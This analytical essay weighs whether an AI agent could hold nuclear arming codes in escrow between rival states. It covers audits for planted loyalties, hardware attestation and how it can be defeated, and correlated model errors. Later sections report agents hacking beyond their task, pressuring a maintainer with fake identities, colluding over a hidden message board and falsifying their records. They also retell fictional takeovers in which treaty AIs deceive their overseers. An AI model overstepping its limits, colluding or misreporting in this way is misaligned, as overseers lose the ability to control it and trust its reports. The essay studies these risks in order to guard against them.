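People may be easier to question than models. Someone has to plant a secret loyalty in the agent, and that person's colleagues may know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim about AI. Wasil, Reed and colleagues give a precedent from finance in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million in awards after a $415 million settlement. North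 could offer South's engineers money and a safe place to live. But South's security services would be watching those engineers, and a small, carefully chosen team might never produce a defector.

### The same model in the store

Once the auditors are satisfied, both states can record the model's fingerprint. They then have to make sure that the program in the store has the same one, and keep making sure for as long as the deposits last. The standard tool is attestation, a signed statement by hardware of which program it is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* gives the usual formula:

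*σ* = Sign(Hash(*code*), *nonce*).

The hash identifies the program, and the nonce is a fresh random number chosen by whoever requests the check. The chip signs both with a secret key that never leaves the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

To check the agent, North sends the chip a random number. The chip computes the fingerprint of the program in its protected memory, signs the fingerprint and the number together, and returns the result, *σ*. North confirms that the signature is genuine, that the fingerprint matches the one from the audit, and that the number is the one it just sent. Without the random number, South could record a valid reply, replace the program, and then send North the recording.

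Vasisht Duddu and Xi He, of the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo, built a working version of the isolated environment that Shumailov and colleagues had proposed, and described it in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026). The parties' private information reaches the secure hardware encrypted, so the server's operator cannot read it. A second model checks each answer for secrets, and a rewriting step removes any it finds.

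Besides the program, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the model's weights, a fingerprint of each party's input, and a record that links the instructions, inputs, model and answer. In the escrow case, South could confirm that the agreed model had produced the answer "release" from the agreed instructions and a particular set of sensor readings. South would not need to see the readings to do this.

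The signing takes little time. With models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip, fingerprinting the weights took about a minute, once, at the start. After that, attestation added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. The check for leaks was much slower. For questions about one party's private document, a model answered in 2 to 3 seconds, the check took another 8.6, and rewriting an answer that failed the check took 29.4 more. The total of about 41 seconds would be tolerable even if the agent had only nine minutes to decide. Duddu and He expect the design to extend to larger models but have not tested it on them.

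In their tests, hostile questions extracted protected details from the unprotected models in roughly half to all of the attempts, and in 4 per cent or fewer once the safeguards against leaks were in place. The details were of kinds that existing software can pick out automatically, such as names, places and dates. North would worry more about an answer that revealed how sharp its satellite images were. An agent that may say only "release" or "withhold" avoids most of this problem, because one word reveals very little, but the problem would return if the states asked for reasons.

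Attestation verifies which model is running, but not whether that model can be trusted. If South planted a loyalty in the model and the auditors missed it, the hardware would still confirm that the agreed model was running.

### Honest hardware

A signature from a chip is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and accept anything signed with its key. That assumption is reasonable for hospitals or banks sharing a server, but rival states cannot simply grant it. Both companies are American, so a rival of the United States would be relying on firms subject to American law. If South's government can compel the manufacturer to hand over its keys, or to build a flaw into one batch of chips, South can run any program it likes and the hardware will still certify it as the agreed one.

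Using two manufacturers brings back the tradeoff from splitting the key. If North and South each supplied a machine, a rigged machine could block a release if both machines had to agree, or force a release if either machine was enough. A third machine from a neutral country could break ties, but very few firms can make advanced chips, and both states would have to trust the firm they chose.

Even if the manufacturer is honest, side channels such as timing, power use or heat could reveal from outside what a chip is doing. Duddu and He close the timing channel by making every answer take the same time, but put other side channels outside the scope of their work. The state hosting the store could have years to attach instruments to the machine. Researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial secure chips, and anyone with such a key can issue false attestations. Scher and Thiergart think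 that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Sealed enclosures like the flexHEG would help if they worked.

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar difficulty with much simpler equipment. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency started the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could verify fissile material from dismantled weapons. Its inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container held such material, but the two governments could not let them take detailed measurements, which might reveal how the weapons worked. Engineers therefore developed an information barrier, which let an instrument make the measurements but display only whether the material had passed agreed tests, such as containing at least a certain amount of plutonium.

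This meant that the two sides distrusted the instrument instead of the container. The host feared that a device from the inspectors might store or transmit what it had measured. The inspectors feared that a device from the host would show a pass for anything, including an empty box. Neither could accept equipment that the other had controlled alone, but if both had time with it, both could tamper with it. Work under the initiative ended in 2002 with much of the method worked out, but the parties never put it into operation.

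The AI agent resembles that instrument, since it would take in secrets and give out a single word, but it is much more complicated. Arms-control engineers have suggested making several identical copies of a measuring device, choosing one at random to use and letting the suspicious side take the others apart. With ten copies, a host that rigged only one would have a 1-in-10 chance of getting it into use, and otherwise the inspectors would take it apart. A host that rigged all ten would certainly get a rigged device into use, but the inspectors would have nine chances to notice the tampering.

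This works well if taking a device apart reveals the tampering. But an H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors, and an examination might miss a change to the chip. If each examination had only a 10 per cent chance of finding the change, nine examinations would all miss it 39 per cent of the time. If the examiners' methods could not detect that kind of change, examining more copies would not help. Older, simpler processors are easier to examine. They could run a short program that compares sensor readings, but not a large AI model.

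Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about physical access, which they think can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors from both states could stand beside the machine while technicians installed the model, seal the room together and watch it around the clock. They would rely less on what the chip reported about itself, but they still could not see inside the chip. The state whose soldiers guarded the building would also have a better chance of reaching the machine unobserved.

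### Whether sufficient verification is enough

Supporters of escrow can fairly reply that no arms agreement has ever had perfect verification. Wasil and colleagues ask that the checks on an AI agreement be very likely to catch a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. They accept that no single method is foolproof and propose using several that make up for one another's weaknesses.

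Combining methods helps when they look for the same fault and, unlike the panels of similar models described earlier, tend not to make the same mistakes. But a good result on one part of the chain cannot make up for a failure on another. If the agent passes five independent checks, each of which leaves North 90 per cent confident in a different part, the chance that all five parts are sound is only 59 per cent.

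The earlier example of the divided prize set two standards for how sure North must be, depending on what a failure would cost. Spreading the permitted risk evenly over the five checks gives these figures:

| If the agent fails, North suffers | Confidence needed in the agent | Confidence needed after each check |
|---|---|---|
| A bad deal | 83% | 96.4% |
| A surprise strike while disarmed | 99% | 99.8% |

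The search for a hidden loyalty is the check least able to deliver this. Suppose North begins by thinking there is a probability *p* that South has planted one, and an audit would find it with probability *d*. If the audit finds nothing, and such audits never raise false alarms, the remaining probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 20 per cent, an audit with the 58 per cent success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench* would reduce it to 9.5 per cent, and one with the 22 per cent rate for the hardest models would reduce it only to 16 per cent. To meet the table's standards, the audit would have to find 85 per cent of loyalties in the milder case and 99 per cent in the severe one. The *AuditBench* rates come from artificial models and a weak auditor, so they are only a rough guide, but they are far below the rates required.

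North can do better by making a loyalty hard to plant. If reading all the data and repeating the whole training run reduced *p* to 1 per cent, North could meet the milder standard without any audit. An audit that found 58 per cent of loyalties would then lower the risk to about 0.4 per cent, which is still twice what the severe standard allows. The states should therefore put more effort into controlling the training than into auditing the finished model.

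An imperfect audit could also deter South from trying. If South gains *G* from a successful hidden loyalty, loses *L* when someone exposes it, and is caught with probability *d*, planting one is a bad bet if *L* is greater than *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*. The loss has to be at least 0.72 times the gain at a 58 per cent chance of detection, and 3.5 times at 22 per cent. Ordinary arms control benefits from this deterrence because the cheater usually has to go on cheating, and the other side can respond when it finds out, but a hidden loyalty needs to work only once. South could gain a disarmed rival if North didn't find it. If North found it before handing over any warheads, South would lose the deal and some reputation, and might plausibly blame an accident of training.

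"Sufficient" verification is therefore a reasonable aim for an agreement whose failure North could survive. The published methods are not good enough for North to deposit all 1,000 of its warheads, and the hardware is as much of an obstacle as the audit. If North deposited only some of them, a disloyal agent could not leave it disarmed, so North could accept a lower standard of verification.

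## What happens if the agent fails, is attacked or is captured

Even if an agent passed every check, its power could fail, a thief could copy its keys, soldiers could storm its site, and within a few years newer AI might be able to outwit it. If North and South rely on one agent, any of these would put control of all 2,000 warheads in doubt at once.

### How a sole custodian fails

A machine that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. For a state under attack, an agent that doesn't respond is as bad as one that wrongly refuses. Random outages would rarely coincide with an attack, but South could wait for an outage or cause one by cutting the power. An agent that is running but misreads the evidence does more damage if no second custodian can overrule it.

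Theft may be worse because it can go unnoticed. A thief who copies the agent's keys leaves the originals in place and can later issue a release that looks genuine. Captors who openly seize the site gain the same power if they can extract the codes from the hardware. An enclosure that burns out when opened would stop them, but it would also destroy the codes, as a bombing would.

Computing sites have already become targets in war. *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (Bloomberg, March 2026) reports direct drone hits on two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damage from a nearby strike to a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) says the attacks forced the facilities offline. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes, so putting the agent in a third country might not keep it out of a war.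 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* describes outages in two zones of the same Amazon region. Cloud companies divide regions into zones so that one can keep running when another fails, but this works better against fires than against an enemy that can target each zone.

### Who gains from destroying the agent

The states have to decide in advance what happens to the deposits if someone destroys the agent. If the agent held the only copy of the codes, the codes are lost and the warheads stay locked until their owners can replace the locks. If the states want to be able to recover the codes, they need a backup elsewhere, such as sealed copies that open once the agent has been silent for a day.

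Whether the codes return to their owners or are lost when the agent is destroyed, some state has a reason to attack it. If they return, a state that is refused its codes can get them by bombing the agent, so the agent can restrain states only as well as its building is defended. If they are lost, destroying the agent disarms both sides, which benefits the side that is stronger without nuclear weapons.

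Suppose North and South split a prize of 1 evenly, and South has the better army. If neither side has nuclear weapons, South would win a war with probability 0.8. Subtracting the earlier war cost of 0.1 each leaves South expecting 0.7 and North 0.1. If both get their codes back, the advantage passes to North, which has rehearsed remounting its warheads. Say North then expects 0.6 and South 0.3, where the missing 0.1 represents the danger of two states rearming in a hurry.

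| What happens to the codes when someone destroys the agent | North expects | South expects | Who does better than the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states get them back | 0.6 | 0.3 | North |
| Both states lose them | 0.1 | 0.7 | South |
| A lottery returns them with probability two-thirds | 0.43 | 0.43 | Neither |

The lottery works here because destroying the agent wastes something whoever wins the draw. A device in the backup store could run the lottery, and the loser would have no codes to dispute the result with. But the odds that remove the temptation to destroy the agent depend on how strong each state thinks its own army is. Rivals have reasons to misreport this, and it changes from year to year.

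The rule on what happens to the codes if the agent is destroyed matters even if nobody attacks. If the codes would disappear, South could get 0.7 by force, so it can demand at least that much in peacetime. If they would be returned, North can demand 0.6. The rule would therefore affect how the two states divide everything else, so they would bargain over the rule too.

In a crisis, returning the codes also creates a race. Let *r* be the probability that whoever strikes the agent first can rearm in time to exploit its lead, and assume that if both strike at once they rearm together. With the payoffs from the deposit game, the calculation is the same as before, except that *r* replaces the risk that the agent fails to return a lone deposit. If *r* is 60 per cent, North should leave the agent alone only if it thinks South is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Once *r* passes two-thirds,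 North should strike whatever it expects South to do. Putting crews on alert raises *r* because they can remount warheads faster, so an ordinary precaution in a crisis could make the agent a target.

If destroying the agent would also erase the codes, North would gain nothing by striking it, and the race would disappear. But North would still have much to fear from a strike by South, and would want its own codes out first. It would be tempted to get them out by faking an attack or breaking into its own stores, so it would try to influence the agent's decision to release the codes rather than attack the building.

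The states could agree to return codes only to the side that had not attacked the agent. But the agent would no longer exist to judge who had done it, and each state could gain by attacking it and framing the other. The states could also have the backup release the codes only after a delay, such as 30 days. Attacking the agent would then not give either state a head start, and the governments would have time to install a replacement. But neither state could use its codes during those 30 days, so South would have a month to exploit its better army.

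### The arithmetic of several agents

A better answer is to run copies of the agent in, say, three countries. The agent could then survive a strike on one machine, which would make the strike pointless. But identical copies would make the same mistakes, so the states would want three agents built by different teams.

If each agent wrongly releases with probability 0.01, the errors are independent and all three must agree, the chance of a wrongful release is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's errors come from something that misleads all three, such as a forged satellite image or an ambiguous clause. That happens with probability 0.001. The chance of a wrongful release becomes

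0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

about one in a thousand. Sharing a tenth of the errors has made the arrangement a thousand times less safe than it looked. Adding more agents hardly helps, because ten agents with the same shared weakness would also fail about once in a thousand cases.

Requiring agreement also makes refusals more common. If each agent wrongly refuses with probability 0.01, at least one blocks a justified release in about 3 per cent of cases (1 − 0.99³). The table compares this with a majority vote.

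| Rule for release | Wrongful release, errors independent | Wrongful release, a tenth shared | Wrongful refusal, errors independent | Wrongful refusal, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Any two of three suffice | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

If errors are independent, requiring unanimity makes wrongful releases about 300 times rarer than requiring a majority, which might justify the extra refusals. If a tenth of errors are shared, unanimity makes wrongful releases only about a fifth rarer, and it still blocks justified releases more than 20 times as often as a majority vote. Shared errors therefore remove most of the reason to require unanimity as a guard against mistakes.

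As with splitting the key, requiring unanimity makes it harder for someone who captures an agent to force a release, but easier to block one. The figures in the table also assume that the agents never cooperate deliberately.

### Evidence that separately built systems fail together

Engineers relied on errors being independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the computer acts on the majority's answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, a task close to the escrow agent's.

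Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without discussing them with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. All 27 were right more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. More than one failed on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight versions failed together.

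The shared faults turned up in programs from both universities. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with the angle between them either 0 or 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Knight and Leveson blame misunderstandings of mathematics, since the specification was clear on these points. They caution that their result comes from one small program and may not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it.

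Forty years later, AI systems did much the same on the same task. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. More than one version failed on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Some versions written by different companies' agents, in different languages, failed on exactly the same inputs. Many versions computed the wrong circle around three points.

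Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority of three, and 68 per cent of the possible trios never failed. Part of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was a broader study, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all the programs.

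These programs had one right answer for every input, whereas the escrow agent would also have to use judgement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more alike among more accurate models, even those built by different companies.

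Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. In its simplest form, the measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82 per cent of them if their errors are independent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their extra agreement is 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity score of 0.5. This score rose with accuracy even between models from different developers, and harder questions seemed to explain little of the rise.

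An agent that can answer only "release" or "withhold" has just one way of being wrong in any given case, so two agents that both err always give the same answer. What matters for the vault is how often they err on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a correlation *φ* among *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

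*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*].

For nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02 per cent of such cases. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

In the example of the three agents, a tenth of errors were shared, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, three agents that each wrongly released 1 per cent of the time would all do so at once in about one case in 250. The right answers in his main tests were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But the models' errors were just as strongly correlated in a further test with fixed answers.

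Evidence from law and medicine on using several models together is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. In *ClinEdge* (2026), all seven systems failed the same 11 of 32 difficult medical cases. Yet pairs of systems agreed on 74 per cent of verdicts, fairly close to the 67 per cent expected if they were independent. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cautions that several common measures of difference between models largely track how capable the models are. After controlling for capability, it finds that shared errors reduce the gain from voting only modestly.

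The states could not settle this by testing their own agents, because confirming a joint error rate of one in a million would take about three million cases without a joint error, by the same arithmetic as for a single agent's false alarms. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

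### Whether rivals' models would differ enough

If North and South built their agents in separate countries, the agents might still make the same errors. The models in Kohli's panel came from American, French and Chinese companies, but this did little to make their errors independent. The French model Mistral Large 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had an error correlation of 0.56, higher than the 0.44 between two models from OpenAI. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven companies reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes.

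There are some signs that models make different mistakes. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) tested American and Chinese models on matching Chinese internet slang with English equivalents. When the American models were wrong, they mostly chose expressions with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek and Qwen, two of the Chinese models, more often mistakenly chose literal translations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten freely downloadable models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. That is better than the result for Kohli's nine models, but still far short of ten independent judges.

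The agents may also differ on the wrong questions. Buyl and colleagues found that models from different countries often disagree about political figures, so North's and South's agents would probably split over whether to believe South's account of an explosion, which would produce deadlock. Yet they could still both misunderstand a seismic signal or a badly drafted clause, and so both wrongly agree to a release. And if all the agents read the same forged satellite image, building them separately would not help.

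The states could look for independent judges outside language models. In Kohli's data, panels of people were worth roughly four to six independent judges, about twice as many as panels of models. One seat could go to a human commission and another to a simple program that checked only sensor readings, and each seat could have its own instruments. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers search for ways every part could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs fail differently. North and South could do the same by attacking their own agents and replacing any pair that the same trick fooled.

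### Replacing the agent

No agent could serve for as long as the warheads last, because chips wear out and a model from 2026 would have to withstand forgeries and intrusions by the AI of 2036. Each time the states replaced the model, they would have to repeat every check, from the training data to the hardware, and the old model's clean record would be weak evidence about its successor.

Commercial models can change a lot between versions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how strongly models favoured people with an elite education when making investments. At all four companies where it compared versions, the 2026 models behaved significantly differently from their 2025 predecessors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with chains of exceptions, such as who qualifies for a benefit. In March 2026 no model approved an ineligible applicant, so every error was a wrongful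 refusal. Six weeks later, several of the paper's results did not recur with the same prompt. A sealed agent would not change without warning, so the states could at least choose when to risk a change.

They would have to balance the risk of a bad handover against the risk of keeping an ageing agent. Let *h* be the chance that a replacement brings in a bad agent that the checks miss. Let the yearly risk from the current agent start at zero and grow by *a* each year. Replacing it every *T* years gives an average yearly risk of

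*h*/*T* + *aT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*h*/*a*). If *h* is 1 per cent and *a* is 0.1 percentage points, the best interval is about four and a half years, and the risk over 30 years is 13 per cent. If faster AI progress makes *a* ten times larger, the best interval falls to 17 months and the risk rises to 35 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but they show why a standard that looks strict for one installation may be too loose for a series of them.

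Every replacement would also reopen the negotiation. If both states must approve the new model, the one that benefits from the old model's leanings can refuse or demand something in return. If one state can replace the model without the other, it can install an agent of its choosing. South could also use an upgrade to capture the agent without storming the building, by corrupting the new version before both states install it.

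With three agents and a majority vote, the states could replace one agent at a time. A new agent could judge the same cases as the others for a year before getting a vote, and even then it could not release anything alone, so a single bad replacement would be survivable. These measures would protect less against errors the agents share. Such errors could become more common if the states always chose the most accurate model available, because the most accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

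Asking the remaining agents to vet the new agent could make this worse. Goel and colleagues found that AI models acting as judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. The states could instead test each candidate on cases the remaining agents get wrong, and accept a slightly less accurate model if it gets more of those right.

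## Whether the agent could act on its own account

The failures considered so far come from error, or from someone corrupting or attacking the agent. The agent might also do something that neither North nor South asked for. The fear that someone will act uninvited is one of the better arguments for having a single custodian, although the people who make that argument are usually thinking of governments and scientists.

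### One decision instead of ten

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects all twenty. This is the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when every country wants what is best for everyone and their estimates are right on average, because whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate.

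Suppose *N* actors can each release something harmful, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the release to be a good idea. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each of ten actors independently has a probability *p* of 0.05 of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If all ten hand the decision to one custodian that is no wiser than they are, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

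The curse also applies in reverse when any one actor can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If a justified release needed the approval of all ten actors, and each independently refused in error 5 per cent of the time, the chance of it being blocked would be about 40 per cent. A single custodian with the same error rate would also reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

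The drawback of a single custodian is that nobody can correct its judgement. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. The rule removes the unilateralist's curse, because the group no longer tends to act too readily, but it does not help if the tallest person is biased or mistaken. They find that a majority vote does better. If three custodians each erred 5 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong in only 0.7 per cent of cases. The evidence on AI models makes that independence doubtful.

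Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how cautious each actor should be if they cannot consult one another. In their example, an action is as likely to be good as bad, and each actor's estimate of its value has a typical error of 1. An actor alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 when two actors could act and to 1 when four could. It rises because an actor's estimate matters only when all the others have decided against acting, and in that case the actor should suspect that its estimate is mistaken.

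An agent tempted to exceed its terms is in that position. It might conclude that erasing all the codes would make everyone safer, while North, South and a neutral government disagree. If each of the four is right 95 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the agent has a 0.3 per cent chance of being right. Even if the agent is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, and the others are still right 95 per cent of the time, its chance is 13 per cent. If North and South were refusing out of self-interest, their disagreement would be weaker evidence, but the agent would need a strong reason to believe they were.

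One objection is that people who defied everyone else have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that history does not clearly favour their advice to conform, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often make the curse manageable. For instance, a researcher can reasonably pass along a promising drug that may have side effects, because later trials exist to find them.

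If the agent released arming codes by mistake, no later step would catch the error. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. An escrow agent would also belong in all three. A disobedient agent might still occasionally prevent a catastrophe by withholding codes that a badly drafted clause told it to release. But the states would be safer writing a power to delay into the agreement than hoping that the agent disobeys only when it is right.

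All of this assumes that the agent wants what is best for everyone and differs from the governments only in its judgement. It might instead misread its mandate, pursue goals of its own, or reach an agreement with the AI systems that North and South use for other work.

### Misreading the mandate

Suppose the sensors disagree about an explosion, and the agent is instructed to establish whether South attacked. An agent with a network connection might break into South's military computers to find out, which its instructions neither requested nor prohibited. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls conduct like this "genie behavior".

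AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes AI agents taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

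According to AISI, the agents did these things to complete the challenge. The institute had neither told them to deceive anyone nor forbidden it. In some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in runs with sound instructions. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents recognised that their actions were real, or how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day.

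A much larger incident had happened earlier in July, when agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents using the message board had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They seem to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass, more than to steal the answers.

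METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment, so misreading does not explain all of their conduct. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. This figure is approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

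An escrow agent that can only answer "release" or "withhold" would have far less room to misbehave than the agents in the two incidents, which had tools, time and an open-ended goal. It could not create a fake identity or break into a company. The incidents would be more relevant if the states let the agent gather its own evidence, which they might be tempted to do because it would otherwise depend on interested parties for all its information.

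Both incidents also suggest that the states should avoid giving the agent impossible tasks. If trainers reward the agent only for reaching the true verdict, it cannot complete a case with too little evidence by permitted means. The states could avoid this by making "withhold" the correct answer whenever the evidence falls short, and by training the agent on many such cases. They should also keep the record of its decisions on a separate, simple device that the agent cannot alter.

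### Goals of its own

An agent might have aims that come neither from its task nor from someone who planted them, as with a hidden loyalty. The 2026 incidents are weak evidence for this, because the agents' wish for a passing score explains most of what they did. Some of the agents METR studied did risk failing their own tasks by running experiments that would help other agents, but the agents they were trying to help also wanted passing scores.

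A custodian with its own aims would be most dangerous if it behaved well until it could gain by misbehaving. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional example, an American AI called Agent-5 that mostly follows the rules and does something underhand only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. The committee overseeing Agent-5 gives it more and more autonomy, partly because nothing bad has happened.

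The story is invented, but its point about evidence is sound. Suppose North thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the escrow agent has aims of its own, and the agent then handles 1,000 routine requests correctly. If an agent with such aims would mishandle 1 per cent of routine requests, North can all but rule out those aims. But if it would behave correctly until a real crisis, North should still put the chance at 20 per cent.

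Newer models may be better at keeping within their limits. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That result does not show whether a model that oversteps has aims of its own or is pursuing its assigned task too hard. The difference matters to North and South because better instructions might fix the second problem but not the first.

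A custodian's scope would be much narrower than a general-purpose model's and easier to state, so it should be easier to keep to. But a custodian would be harder to pause if doubts arose about it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, whereas North and South could not suspend their custodian without deciding what should happen to 2,000 warheads in the meantime.

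They could not wait for an investigation either. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether copies of a model colluded or deceived people, and whether something in the training caused the behavior. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. If the agent had released North's codes without cause, South would want to know within hours whether the agent was about to do something else.

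### Coming to terms with the rivals' AIs

North and South would each have other AI systems, which might advise their leaders, prepare their evidence and help build the agent. The agent could reach an understanding with these systems without either government knowing. The two best-known accounts of this are fictional and involve a treaty AI called Consensus-1.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China keep racing, and each comes to depend on an AI whose goals differ from its makers'. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. By 2029 both countries have built frightening new arsenals, and their AIs propose a way out in which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the replacement. But Consensus-1 is really a compromise between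 the two AIs, and it inherits their goals. With no rival left, it waits until it is sure of winning, then kills almost everyone in 2030.

The monitors in the story confirm that the agreed program is running, but they fail because the AIs designed it and nobody else understands what it will do. Real-world attestation has the same limit. If North's and South's AIs did most of the work of building the escrow agent, both governments could verify its fingerprint and still have the wrong agent.

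Consensus-1 returns in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The scenario involves three powerful AIs. Elara-3 is American and loyal to its makers, Deep-2 is Chinese and loyal to no one, and Agent-4 has escaped from an American company and spread to other countries. War seems close, and all three would rather settle. They agree that Deep-2 will eventually get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

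None of the AIs can rely on the others to keep this bargain as their relative strength changes, so they design Consensus-1 to enforce it. In public, Consensus-1 enforces an arms control treaty on AI. Only the most senior American officials know about the bargain between the AIs. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and manufacturing suitable chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. The arrangement works, and Consensus-1 arbitrates impartially between the AIs. China's leaders, who had relied on Deep-2, find out too late that it has betrayed them.

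This story is in some ways more troubling for escrow, because its treaty AI faithfully keeps an agreement that most signatories of the public treaty were never party to. The scenario compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept so that their neighbours can't rob them. The AIs are right to trust it because they designed it, but most leaders trust it mistakenly, because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, can't see through the AIs' deceptions, and have few alternatives except war. North and South might also feel they had few alternatives, and they would then be least inclined to examine what they were signing.

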